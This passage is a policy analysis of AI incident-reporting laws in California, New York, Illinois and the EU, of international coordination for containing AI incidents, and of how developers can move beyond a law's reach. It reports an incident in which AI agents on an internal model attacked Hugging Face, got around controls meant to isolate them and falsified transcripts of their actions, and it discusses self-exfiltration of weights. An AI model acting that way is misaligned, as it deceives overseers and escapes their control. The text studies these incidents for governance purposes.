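The injury requirement for stolen weights is harder to defend. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The best time to act is therefore before anyone is hurt, but California does not require a report at that stage. The condition was added to the bill late, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. SB 53 uses a broader definition of critical safety incident to decide which employees get whistleblower protection. That definition also includes weight theft that leads to damage to or loss of property.

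New York first adopted a wider trigger but later replaced it. The original RAISE Act listed the theft, accidental release or "escape of model weights" among reportable safety incidents, according to the National Law Review. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* notes that the act also required demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but not actual harm. In March 2026 the governor signed an amendment that replaced this list. The bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) contains California's four categories almost word for word.

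Illinois followed in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the third state to adopt the same core template, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four categories. Common definitions make it easier for companies to comply and for officials to compare reports, but they also mean that an incident too mild to meet California's definitions will go unreported in all three states.

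New York could correct this at least partly without a new statute. The amended act authorises the state's AI office to make rules and to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. California's emergency office has no similar power to add categories of incident.

All frontier developers must report, but the fines in all three states apply only to "large" ones, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of that combined revenue. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for later violations. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold could ignore the reporting duty without risking these fines.

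The deadlines also depend on what a company knows. In California the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois the 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI had documented the Australian breach by 12 August. If the breach had qualified, a 72-hour limit would have expired on about 15 August and a 15-day limit on 27 August, both well before the company wrote to Services Australia. But the reports would have gone to American state officials, who have no duty to tell Australia.

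Most everyday harm falls outside the American laws. Grok's sexualised images fit none of the four categories, and neither would the dosage app's mistakes, because a wrong answer to a parent is not a loss of control. The EU's broader list includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The second category arguably covers the images of children.

### Did European law cover the Hugging Face attack?

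The EU definition has a different weakness, which is that legislators did not adapt it to general-purpose models, although the duty in Article 55 depends on it. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to one of the listed harms (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Legislators had written the act for systems with a specific purpose, and they added the chapter on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

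The Institute for Law & AI applied this definition to the Hugging Face attack. Nobody died or fell ill, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and there was no public evidence of a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion was serious harm to property. For AI systems, "property" seems to mean physical objects, whereas SB 53 expressly counts intangible property. The agents damaged no physical objects, so Article 55, read literally, required no report.

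The Commission has tried to fix the definition through guidance. Its guidelines on general-purpose models treat "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily sign and follow to show compliance, has a similar rule. OpenAI has signed it. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces the rules on models, and it has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. Signatories therefore have good reason to treat the Code's reporting rule as an obligation.

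This wording less clearly covers a model that attacks someone else. The Commission's examples are cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", or copying a model's weights out of a secure environment. The Institute argues that "self" shows the model can be the attacker as well as the target. That is weak evidence that the wording covers attacks on others, because a model that copies out its own weights still causes a breach at its developer, whereas Hugging Face was an outside company. The Code provides better support because signatories must report when their model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to a serious cybersecurity breach, and that phrase does not limit the breach to the developer's own network.

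If the rule does apply, the attack was probably serious enough to require a report. About 1,200 agents were involved, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and separate from each other, and some falsified the transcripts of their own actions.

Internal models may fall outside the AI Act, which broadly applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market. OpenAI said IM1, the main model in the attack, was "not intended for public release". Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July 2026, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Institute argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident under the act, and that the report must then also cover IM1, because an account that left out the main model would lack the "relevant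 information" that Article 55 requires.

This argument is reasonable, but it would make the duty depend on a coincidence. If the same attack had involved IM1 alone, OpenAI could have argued much more strongly that it owed the EU no report. Some scholars think the act covers a model from the start of its development if the company intends to sell it in the EU, but that reading would not cover a model the company never intends to sell. The unreleased model that got into the Australian portal may have been such a model.

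OpenAI's decision to report the Hugging Face attack does not establish what the law requires either. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack publicly, so it had little to lose by reporting it, and it may have done so as a courtesy. Its silence about RubyGems is consistent with a narrow reading of the duty to report, but nobody outside the company knows whether that was the reason.

The Institute wants the AI Office to confirm that serious incidents include attacks by a model, and near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. It would also extend reporting to internal models with a foreseeable, substantial effect in the EU, though it doubts whether the current act allows this. Finally, it suggests rewarding companies for reporting. Reporting an incident already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing, but the Institute would add either a legal safe harbour from sanctions, as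 in aviation, or a promise from the AI Office to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

### Proposed changes to SB 53

The American laws deal with internal models more directly. SB 53 requires a report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also regularly send the emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a company that assesses this risk less thoroughly has less to send.

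SB 53 may still not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Of the law's four categories of reportable incident, deception fits best, because some agents falsified their transcripts. But OpenAI would have had to conclude that the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that no developer can make that judgement with confidence. Public data also do not show whether IM1 took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If it took fewer, SB 53 only encourages a report. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing, so the threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous.

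California is already reconsidering its definition. Executive Order N-9-26 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend amendments that would cover loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. In its own recommendations to the state, the Institute puts the definition first. It would make four events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm:

- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or theft
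- a model getting around its developer's controls
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model
- damage to critical infrastructure or its disruption

Developers would also report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage that a model materially contributed to through one of the catastrophic risks or through automated AI research. They would then have to report the case of the chemical weapon that injured 40 people.

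This list is useful because a developer can observe these events without predicting a catastrophe. The item on controls is its weak point. An agent that ignores a minor restriction during training has got around a control, and a company running billions of training tasks may see this often. Unless regulators define the item narrowly, the few reports that matter could be hard to find.

The Institute would place the reporting duty on the developer, so it would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below 10²⁶ operations and those still in training. Developers would have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder to avoid the reporting deadline by not looking for them. They would also report near misses and anything else they considered important for public safety, public health or national security. The emergency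 office could add reporting categories by regulation.

Other amendments concern what happens after a report. A developer's report can currently be very brief, because it only has to date the event, explain why the law covers it, mention any link to internal use and summarise what happened. Updates are optional, and SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to demand a technical investigation. The Institute would let the office compel records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, and examine the systems with outside experts. Companies would have to keep evidence for five years. Large developers would replace their present summaries with quarterly reports on each type of catastrophic risk, and would send an update within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially. These powers may matter more than an earlier deadline to the people who have to contain an incident,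 since Services Australia could not have learned from a one-paragraph notice which credentials to replace.

### Passing reports abroad

The EU has the clearest power to share what it learns. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary. The two sides must first have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange must respect international and trade agreements. Officials are unlikely to negotiate an arrangement in the days after a theft or an attack, so the power is of little use in an emergency unless one already exists. Without one, they could still send a general warning that leaves out confidential details, such as advice to check government portals for intrusions by AI agents.

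California's officials may share incident reports with fewer recipients. The attorney general and the emergency office can send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The list does not mention foreign governments or other developers with the same vulnerability, and the Institute thinks it only arguably includes other American states. An Australian official could not obtain a report through a public-records request either, because SB 53 exempts these reports. The public will get an annual summary of anonymised information from 2027. Illinois has much the same rules, with its first annual summary due by 2029.

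New York's wording is looser. Its office may send reports to "other governmental entities", taking into account the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The act does not define that phrase or limit it to the United States. The text therefore seems to allow the office to send a company's report to a foreign government, such as Australia's, though a cautious lawyer might want clearer authority first.

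The Institute's amendments would let California's emergency office share reports with the federal government and other states, send confidential alerts to exposed developers, and publish anonymised findings quickly. They would not add foreign governments to the list of recipients, so a country like Australia would still depend on Washington or the published findings. All of these laws leave developers free to warn foreign governments themselves, but the American ones do not require them to warn the country where the harm occurred.

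### A theft of model weights

Suppose a large developer based in California has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and sells access to it in New York, Illinois and the EU. Intruders copy the weights from its servers in California to a rented machine in country F. The company discovers the theft a week later and has no evidence that anyone has used the copy.

In California, the company has no duty to report the theft because nobody has been hurt. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger does not apply either, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. This might change if the model had deceived the developer in order to copy out its own weights. New York and Illinois will treat the theft the same way from January 2027. New York's original text could have required a report within 72 hours if there was evidence that the theft had increased the risk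 of critical harm.

In the EU, Article 73 would not apply even after 2027, because the stolen weights are not a high-risk system and have not caused any of the listed harms. Article 55 is more likely to require a report. The literal definition still requires harm, but the Commission's guidelines give the exfiltration of model parameters as an example of a serious breach. A company that has signed the Code should report to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. One that has not signed could argue that the guidelines do not bind it. If the thieves had taken a model that the company used only internally, even a signatory could dispute that it had to report.

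China's generative AI rules would not require a report even if F were China, because nobody has offered a service to the public there or produced illegal content. The cybersecurity rules would be more likely to apply if the victim were a Chinese developer robbed in China, because they grade incidents by measures such as financial loss and do not require physical injury.

So the AI Office may be the only regulator entitled to hear about the theft, but only F's police can seize the machine. The AI Office can share the confidential details with F if the EU has an arrangement with it. The company would probably call the FBI, which could ask F's police for help, but no AI law would require the company to make that call or the FBI to make that request. If someone later used the stolen copy to injure a person, California's 15-day reporting period would begin when the developer found out, and by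 then the thieves could have sent the weights to several other countries.

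## Why would incident response need many countries to take part?

Once thieves have sent a stolen model to several countries, the police in each can seize only the copies on their own territory. The argument for broad participation generalises from cases like this. It has four premises:

1. Harm from AI systems crosses borders.
2. No single country has all the records, technical means and legal powers to stop that harm.
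3. A country that stays out of the response leaves a gap that can undo the others' work.
4. Countries acting separately spend too little on closing such gaps, because most of the benefit goes to others.

If all four are true, many countries must take part, and they should agree beforehand on what each will do.

Some AI harms can be contained within one country, though advocates tend to write as if none can. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, argues for treaties partly on the ground that AI harms "cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries". Gomez and colleagues put ten incidents through their flowchart and found that five called for international coordination, two for an alert to other countries and three for no international response. They chose the ten to cover different kinds of risk, so the numbers don't show how often incidents cross borders.

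Usually no country has everything it needs to respond, as the dosage case showed, but this only establishes that it needs some other countries. The argument that it needs many relies on the claim about gaps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more careful claim that success depends on whether coordination covers "the actors and activities relevant to the hazard". One absent country may ruin a response or make no difference, depending on how national efforts combine.

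### How national efforts combine

Economists have studied this question for public goods, such as clean air, which benefit people whether or not they pay and which one person can use without leaving less for others. Everyone is therefore tempted to free-ride, that is, to let others pay. Governments can get around this by taxing their citizens, but there is no world government to tax countries, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

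Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of the contributions to it. In the table, xᵢ is country i's effort, and X is the protection that all n countries receive. The city walls example comes from Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*.

| Rule | Formula | A city's defences | Closest task in incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
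| Summed effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, as strong as the builders' combined work | Detecting a pattern of harm |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | A wall that attackers climb at its lowest point | Containing copies of a model |
| Best effort | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Finding a technical fix |

Countries may neglect a task less when it needs all of them than when one of them can do it for everyone. Under the weakest-link rule, a country that does less than the others loses protection itself, so it has good reason to match them. Under the best-effort rule, each country can wait for another to do the work. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with public goods that depend on summed effort, those under the weakest-link rule are less undersupplied and those under the best-effort rule are more undersupplied. Harrison and Hirshleifer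 (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in laboratory games.

If countries match each other's effort, those that expect little from each other will all do little. In Varian's two-player model, this problem disappears if one player visibly moves first. The other then matches that effort, up to the level the less motivated player is willing to support.

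### Detection

Suppose the dosage app poisons 40 children in 20 countries, two in each. No health ministry would find two cases suspicious, but all the reports together would show a pattern. If five countries do not report, the total falls to 30, still enough to show the pattern. Each additional country helps, but no single country can block the effort by refusing to take part. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, which compares nine policy areas, therefore puts incident monitoring among those that gain most from international cooperation.

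When harm is concentrated, the number of countries taking part matters less than whether they include the places and languages in which a fault would appear. If the app makes mistakes only in D's main language, reports from 15 countries that speak other languages will not reveal them, so the system needs reports from D or its neighbour E.

A developer's records can sometimes replace government reports. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Health ministries would have struggled to count them. But these records only cover harm that leaves traces in the developer's systems. According to Gomez and Machado, some state-run influence campaigns left no traces in any developer's systems, and only intelligence services and investigative journalists noticed them.

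### Containing a model that the developer hosts

While a model runs only on its developer's servers, containment follows the best-effort rule. Besides the developer's options in the dosage case, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists isolating the servers that answer requests and restricting what agents can do. One company can take these steps for the whole world, and one government with power over that company can order it to, so nineteen more governments would add nothing technically. The United States used such power in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two models.

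Many countries might still need to take part before any country will act. For a good that countries either supply or don't, Barrett compares the cost, C, with B₁, the benefit to the country that gains most. If B₁ is greater than C, that country may well supply the good alone. If C is greater than B₁ but less than all countries' combined benefits, the good is worth having, but no country gains by paying for it alone.

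Suppose that switching off a faulty function costs the developer's country $10 million in lost business and prevents $2 million of harm in each of 20 countries, including the developer's own. The total benefit is $40 million, but the developer's government, counting only effects at home, sees a net loss of $8 million. The other countries would have to compensate it or press the company directly by threatening to close their markets. A broad coalition is therefore useful against a hosted model mainly as a source of pressure. In the Grok case, governments could have applied plenty of pressure, but they split it among separate demands.

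### Containing copies

Copies are harder to contain because a single surviving one can serve users anywhere. Suppose a model has reached 20 countries, and each independently has a 95% chance of finding and disabling every copy on its territory. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To raise the overall chance of success to 95%, each country would need a success rate of about 99.7%. Countries outside the agreement count too, because a copy of the AI there is just as dangerous.

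The 0.36 figure assumes that the countries succeed or fail independently of one another. If all 20 police forces work from the same list of suspect servers, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of complete success could be as high as 0.95. The chance could also be zero, if the thieves always manage to keep a copy alive in exactly one country, which varies from case to case. Each country then succeeds 19 times out of 20, but the 20 never all succeed at once. Thieves who move copies to wherever the police are slowest would push the chance towards zero, so 0.36 may be too optimistic for a deliberate theft.

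The calculation also treats anything short of complete success as failure. That is reasonable for a model that can run cyberattacks from any server, but not for the dosage app. If 19 of 20 countries block the app, most of the children are safe.

Some countries that join will lack the technical capacity to find copies, and their signing does not raise the minimum. Smallpox eradication, another weakest-link task, shows that outside help can solve this problem but is hard to obtain. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977. In an essay for Resources, *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett notes that isolating the patient and vaccinating his contacts were essential, and that Somalia then had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that eradication could succeed today.

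Foreign aid for smallpox eradication cost about $100 million over roughly ten years, while eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, voluntary contributions were meagre and the programme nearly failed. Funding AI incident response would probably be less obviously worthwhile to donors, and many poorer countries would need the help. In the same Task Force volume, Heather Baser finds that most developing countries lack the capacity to negotiate over global public goods or to carry out what other countries agree.

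Shared response plans might cost less than building full expertise everywhere. *A Blueprint for Collaborative Cybersecurity Operations Centres* (2026) proposes them for the EU so that less experienced teams can follow well-defined steps during an attack. But having a plan does not prove that a team can carry it out. Participants in The Future Society's discussion observed that many organisations have never tested their plans, and that staff forget their training or find that newer AI has made it obsolete.

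Open-weight models pose a more basic problem, because copies can stay hidden. Smallpox eradication was feasible partly because surveillance was good and the virus had no animal host. Health authorities gave up on eradicating yellow fever after discovering that monkeys also carried it. A downloaded model on a disconnected disk is a similar hidden reservoir. Removing every copy of a popular open-weight model would require every country to take part, and even that would not be enough, because no police force can search every disk.

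Countries can still limit the damage by blocking public hosts of the model and repairing the systems it attacks. These measures are closer to what *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls a "weaker-link" good, for which the smallest effort has the most influence on the outcome but extra effort elsewhere still helps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls open-weight AI a "universal technology" and recommends linking national response teams across borders, but it puts domestic detection and response first. That order makes sense if recall is impossible, because a hospital with repaired software is safer even when other countries do nothing.

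A recent theft is easier to manage. In the first hours, there may be only one copy on one machine, in which case only country F has to act. Each day of delay may increase the number of countries that have to act, so a fast response by a few can make a response by many unnecessary. There is little research on this. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which matches types of incident to containment measures, does not cover international coordination and lists this among its most significant limitations.

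### Repair and learning

One capable team can find a technical fix for everyone. Barrett gives the example of the polio vaccines. A private American foundation paid researchers to develop them for Americans, and countries everywhere now use them. The benefit to the United States alone exceeded the cost, so no treaty was necessary.

This works less well for people whom the capable countries have little reason to help. Around 2000, about 10% of the world's health research money went to diseases that made up 90% of the disease burden. The developer in A could similarly neglect the wrong doses in D's language if it earns little there. D may then need other countries to pay for the repair or press for it, even though one team could do the technical work.

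How the fix reaches users depends on who controls the model. A developer can update a hosted model for all customers at once, but everyone who runs an open-weight copy must install the fix separately. Warning the parents and treating the children are local tasks that require only the affected countries to take part.

Every country can learn from a single good investigation of a failure, but investigators learn more from forty cases than from two, so having more members helps. More members also increase the risk of leaks, and companies will be less candid if more governments, including their own country's rivals, can read what they write. A system could avoid much of this problem by giving a few investigators the full record and sending everyone else only the lessons.

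### Would a small coalition be enough?

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so a coalition of a few countries could reach nearly every hosted frontier model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that "coalitions", which need not include everyone, are often the best way to address AI risks.

Barrett gives a general reason why small groups of countries cooperate more easily. An agreement lasts only if its members can credibly threaten severe punishment for a country that breaks it. Two countries on a shared lake can each promise to cut pollution for as long as the other does. In a large group, the remaining members would hurt themselves by polluting again to punish one country, so the threat is not credible. For example, other governments went ahead with the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, even after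 the United States declined to ratify it.

Seeking wide membership can also weaken what members promise. Governments are free to stay out of a treaty, so negotiators often reduce its demands to persuade more governments to join. Barrett thinks this happened with the Kyoto Protocol. A hundred governments might agree to warn each other about AI incidents, but far fewer would agree to shut down a profitable domestic service at a foreign government's request.

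The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that a treaty can sometimes be both broad and deep. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and richer members later paid poorer ones for the extra cost of complying. The treaty took effect only once at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of consumption had ratified it, so no country had to act almost alone. Barrett's evidence for a trade-off between breadth and depth is theory and a handful of cases like this one, not a statistical comparison of treaties, so the trade-off is better treated as a risk than as a rule that always holds.

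The trade-off matters less for duties that are easy to meet and become more useful as others adopt them, such as using a common format for incident reports. Governments could therefore have many countries share warnings, while a smaller group also accepts duties to investigate and stop incidents.

When only a small group of countries takes part, outsiders can profit from its restraint. Shipowners, for example, could avoid Atlantic tuna quotas by registering their boats in a country outside the agreement. A small group would also have no power over a new AI developer in a country that had not joined, and little power over copies of AI systems already there. Its small size is less of an advantage when the key members are strategic rivals. If only developers' home countries belong, the members will hear late about harm elsewhere and may have little reason to stop it.

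### Exchanging plans in advance

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) addresses the premise that countries and companies spend too little on response. Frontier developers have published policies on when they will hold back a dangerous model. According to Mengesha, these policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how a company would work with others once prevention fails.

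Mengesha attributes the neglect to concentrated costs and diffuse benefits. A company that slows its development, limits a product or pays an emergency team to stand by bears the whole expense. The benefit is spread over everyone who avoids harm, including competitors that paid nothing. Companies also have reasons to keep their plans vague, because a precise commitment weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and a false alarm can damage their credibility.

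Uncertainty about other people's plans makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate change, in which players had to invest together to avoid a catastrophe. When the players did not know exactly where the danger threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though they preferred the cooperative outcome. In an AI emergency, a cloud provider might similarly hesitate to cut off a customer if it did not know whether the developer or the government was about to act.

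The proposed remedy is a "Scenario Response Registry", for which an independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself to outside servers. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and update the scenarios after exercises and real incidents. Only those who needed the sensitive plans could see them.

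Such an exchange might have helped Australia. If OpenAI had filed a plan for responding if an agent broke into a foreign government's system, officials could have seen beforehand whether the company meant to warn the victim at once or finish its own investigation first. They could have objected then, instead of learning of OpenAI's approach only after a breach.

But knowing the plans does not make them less burdensome to carry out, so the exchange does more to address uncertainty than free-riding. Mengesha would also reward good plans, for instance with access to government contracts, and require some filers to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. These incentives depend on an authority with power over the filers, so a national government could apply them to companies in its territory, but no authority could apply them to governments.

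Mengesha accepts that global coordination of this kind is unrealistic for now and suggests starting within single countries or between pairs of them. Even two participants gain from knowing each other's plans. Similarly, Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, suggests that existing bodies such as the Financial Stability Board could prepare protocols and activate them without waiting for states to agree. Neither idea has been tested in a real AI emergency. Mengesha also warns that organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that a full registry could give everyone false confidence.

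### How many countries does each stage need?

The answer depends mainly on who can run the model.

| Stage | Only the developer runs the model | Other people hold copies |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Many, chosen to cover the places and languages where people use it | Many, including those where the copies are running |
| Containment | One with power over the developer, if it is willing to act | Every country where someone can run a copy; after a wide open-weight release, even that is not enough |
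| Repair | One for the fix, plus the affected countries to help victims | One for the fix, plus each country where people must install it |
| Learning | One with full access to the evidence; reports from others improve the result | The same, though the evidence is more scattered |

Incident response strictly needs near-universal participation only when the goal is to eliminate every copy of a model. Even then, it needs only the countries where someone can run a copy, which may not be all of them. The largest models need specialised chips that relatively few data centres have, while a small model can run on a laptop almost anywhere. If a large model is stolen, governments could begin with the countries that host those data centres.

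## How can developers and harms move to weaker jurisdictions?

A thief who copies a model can run it in whichever country's police are slowest to act. A developer that wants to escape a law has more choices, most of which don't involve moving staff or computers. It has to remove whatever connection brings it under that law.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains several such factors. The act applies to companies that place a system or model on the EU market or put a system into service there, to companies in the EU that use an AI system, and to companies elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) looked for ways around the act that would obey its wording but defeat its purpose. They found many, but because the act was new, they had little evidence of companies using them and relied mostly on parallels from other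 fields.

### Moving the seat

A company can avoid laws that apply because of where it is established by moving its headquarters. Moving does little to reduce its duties under the AI Act, because a provider that sells a model in the EU has the same duties "irrespective of" where it is based. A developer that moved from Paris to Dubai and kept its French customers would have an additional duty, because a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the market, according to the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025).

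Many foreign companies seem to have understood that being outside the EU does not protect them from its AI Act. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) describes an analysis of 2,973 companies worldwide, in which 47% of those that cited the act in their disclosures had headquarters outside the EU. Citing the act doesn't show that these companies comply with it, but they would have less reason to mention it if distance protected them.

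Moving a company's seat can still make a law harder to enforce, because officials can seize little from a company with no office or bank account in their country. The choice of country may also matter within the EU, where member states run regulatory sandboxes that let companies develop and test AI under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that national authorities may interpret the act differently and that some developers will look for the least strict sandbox. Those developers would still be subject to the act, but under a regulator they had chosen.

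### Training or hosting abroad

Developers can avoid laws that depend on where a model is trained by training it abroad. Copyright is the clearest case. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues point out that it is unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. A developer might therefore train on copyrighted books in a more permissive country and sell the finished model in the EU.

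Hosting a service abroad is a weaker defence when its users are in the regulating country. Google argued that Illinois's biometric privacy law did not apply to it because the relevant conduct took place on remote cloud servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

A company could also put a person between the foreign server and the European customer. Suppose a German lender sends loan applications to a contractor outside the EU. The contractor's AI system scores them, an employee there reads the scores and decides, and only the decision goes back to Germany. Recital 22 in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble describes a similar arrangement and concludes that the act should apply. But in its example, the AI system's output returns to the EU. The contractor could argue that what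 returned was a human decision, even if the employee followed every score without thinking.

### Leaving a market

A company that stops serving a country removes the most important connecting factor, its sales there. One small service, Undress.cc, has done this under pressure from Ofcom, the British regulator. Undress.cc is a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make photographs of real people appear nude. Ofcom opened its case in May 2025 because the site did not seem to check its users' ages effectively (*Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, 2025).

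Soon afterwards, Itai Tech blocked visitors with British internet addresses. That November, Ofcom (2025) fined the company £50,000, taking the withdrawal into account, and another £5,000 for failing to answer an information request on time. Itai Tech paid, and Ofcom closed the case in January 2026.

The block made it harder for British children to reach the site, which was the purpose of the age-check rule, but it left the product unchanged for users everywhere else.

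### Keeping a model internal

A developer can also avoid placing a model on the market by using it only inside the company. The developer gives up far less this way than by leaving, because it can keep selling other models while the internal one writes code or helps design its successor. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A company could also keep a model internal permanently.

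Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers such a model. The argument for coverage is fairly strong for AI systems, because the act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use in the Union", which could include giving a coding assistant to staff in a Paris office. The act has no equivalent wording for general-purpose models and applies to them only if the company places them on the market.

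The European Commission interprets that requirement broadly. Its guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. But the act excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Yew and colleagues point out that the act does not clearly bar commercial research from the research exclusion.

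A cautious developer could therefore keep an internal model away from its European staff and products and have a good argument that the act does not apply. The model's agents could still reach European computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running mainly on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release. California's SB 53 makes this approach less useful because it also covers internal use.

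### Selling through an intermediary

Another route is to change who counts as the model's provider. Suppose the developer of the model behind the dosage app supplies the model only to firms outside the EU, and the app firm in country C sells the app in France. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is then on the EU market and the developer is normally its provider. But if the developer has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the app firm becomes the provider instead.

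This rule ensures that someone is responsible for the model, but that party may be unable to repair it. If the model were powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the app firm would have to report serious incidents to the AI Office without having the developer's training records or test results. The developer could keep collecting fees that come partly from French customers. A regulator might doubt that an exclusion was unequivocal if the developer knew about those customers, but the guidelines do not discuss such a case.

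### Releasing open weights

The AI Act can still apply to a developer that publishes a model's weights. The Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market if people in the EU can download it. The act relaxes some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk.

The release instead separates the service from the developer, because whoever runs a copy chooses the country it runs in. Most people who adapt a copy do not take on the developer's duties either. The Commission treats them as providers only if they significantly change the model's abilities or risks. Its rough test is whether the adaptation took more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and few adaptations come close. Somebody who uses little computing power to remove a model's safeguards could stay far below that threshold, although the risk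 might rise a great deal.

A developer can release a model's weights openly while excluding some jurisdictions in the licence. In September 2025, Tencent (2025), a Chinese technology company, published an image model called Hunyuan Image 3.0 under a licence that excludes the EU, Britain and South Korea. Tencent may have had several reasons for this. The licence denies people in France permission to use the model but does not prevent them from running it. If one of them used it to make abusive images, Tencent could reply that it had never offered the model there.

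### Geoblocking only where the law requires it

Geoblocking exploits laws that apply based on the user's location. X took this approach with Grok in January 2026, when it announced that it would block some sexualised images "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to DW. A company that geoblocks properly may obey every law and still displace the harm to places where no law forbids it.

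How well a geoblock protects a country depends on whether the user and the victim are in the same place. With the dosage app, the parent who asks the question and the child who takes the medicine are together, so a block in country D protects children in D. With sexualised images, the user and the victim may live in different countries. Suppose a service makes 1,000 images a day of people in D, 800 for users in D and 200 for users elsewhere. A perfect block in D would prevent only the 800. A geoblock gives even less protection against cyberattacks, because the attacker can be far from the victim.

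Just Security warns that without coordination "the most permissive rules set the floor". That is true of harms that cross borders, like the images and the cyberattack, but much less true of the dosage app, because a strict country can protect its own residents even if its neighbours do nothing.

Regulators may also overestimate what they have achieved. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that companies respond rationally to rules by moving functions across borders or replacing a regulated practice with a less visible one. The regulation then appears to succeed while the harm reappears elsewhere in another form. In the example, officials in D would see local use fall to zero and might not learn about the 200 images unless victims came forward.

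### Users and criminals who choose for themselves

Users can bypass a geoblock on their own. Most blocks rely on the visitor's internet address, which a virtual private network (VPN) replaces with that of a server elsewhere. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that people could not reach Undress.cc from a British address. A person in London who connected through a server abroad would have had a foreign address instead.

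The AI Act is unclear about who is responsible in such a case. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) notes that the article covers foreign providers when their system's output is "used" in the EU, while the preamble refers to output "intended" for use there. Under the article's wording, a single French user with a VPN could bring a provider under the act even though it had blocked France. A provider could escape the preamble's wording by setting up a block, even if it knew thousands of people were evading it. A more sensible test would be whether the provider knew about these users and profited from them, but neither text includes one.

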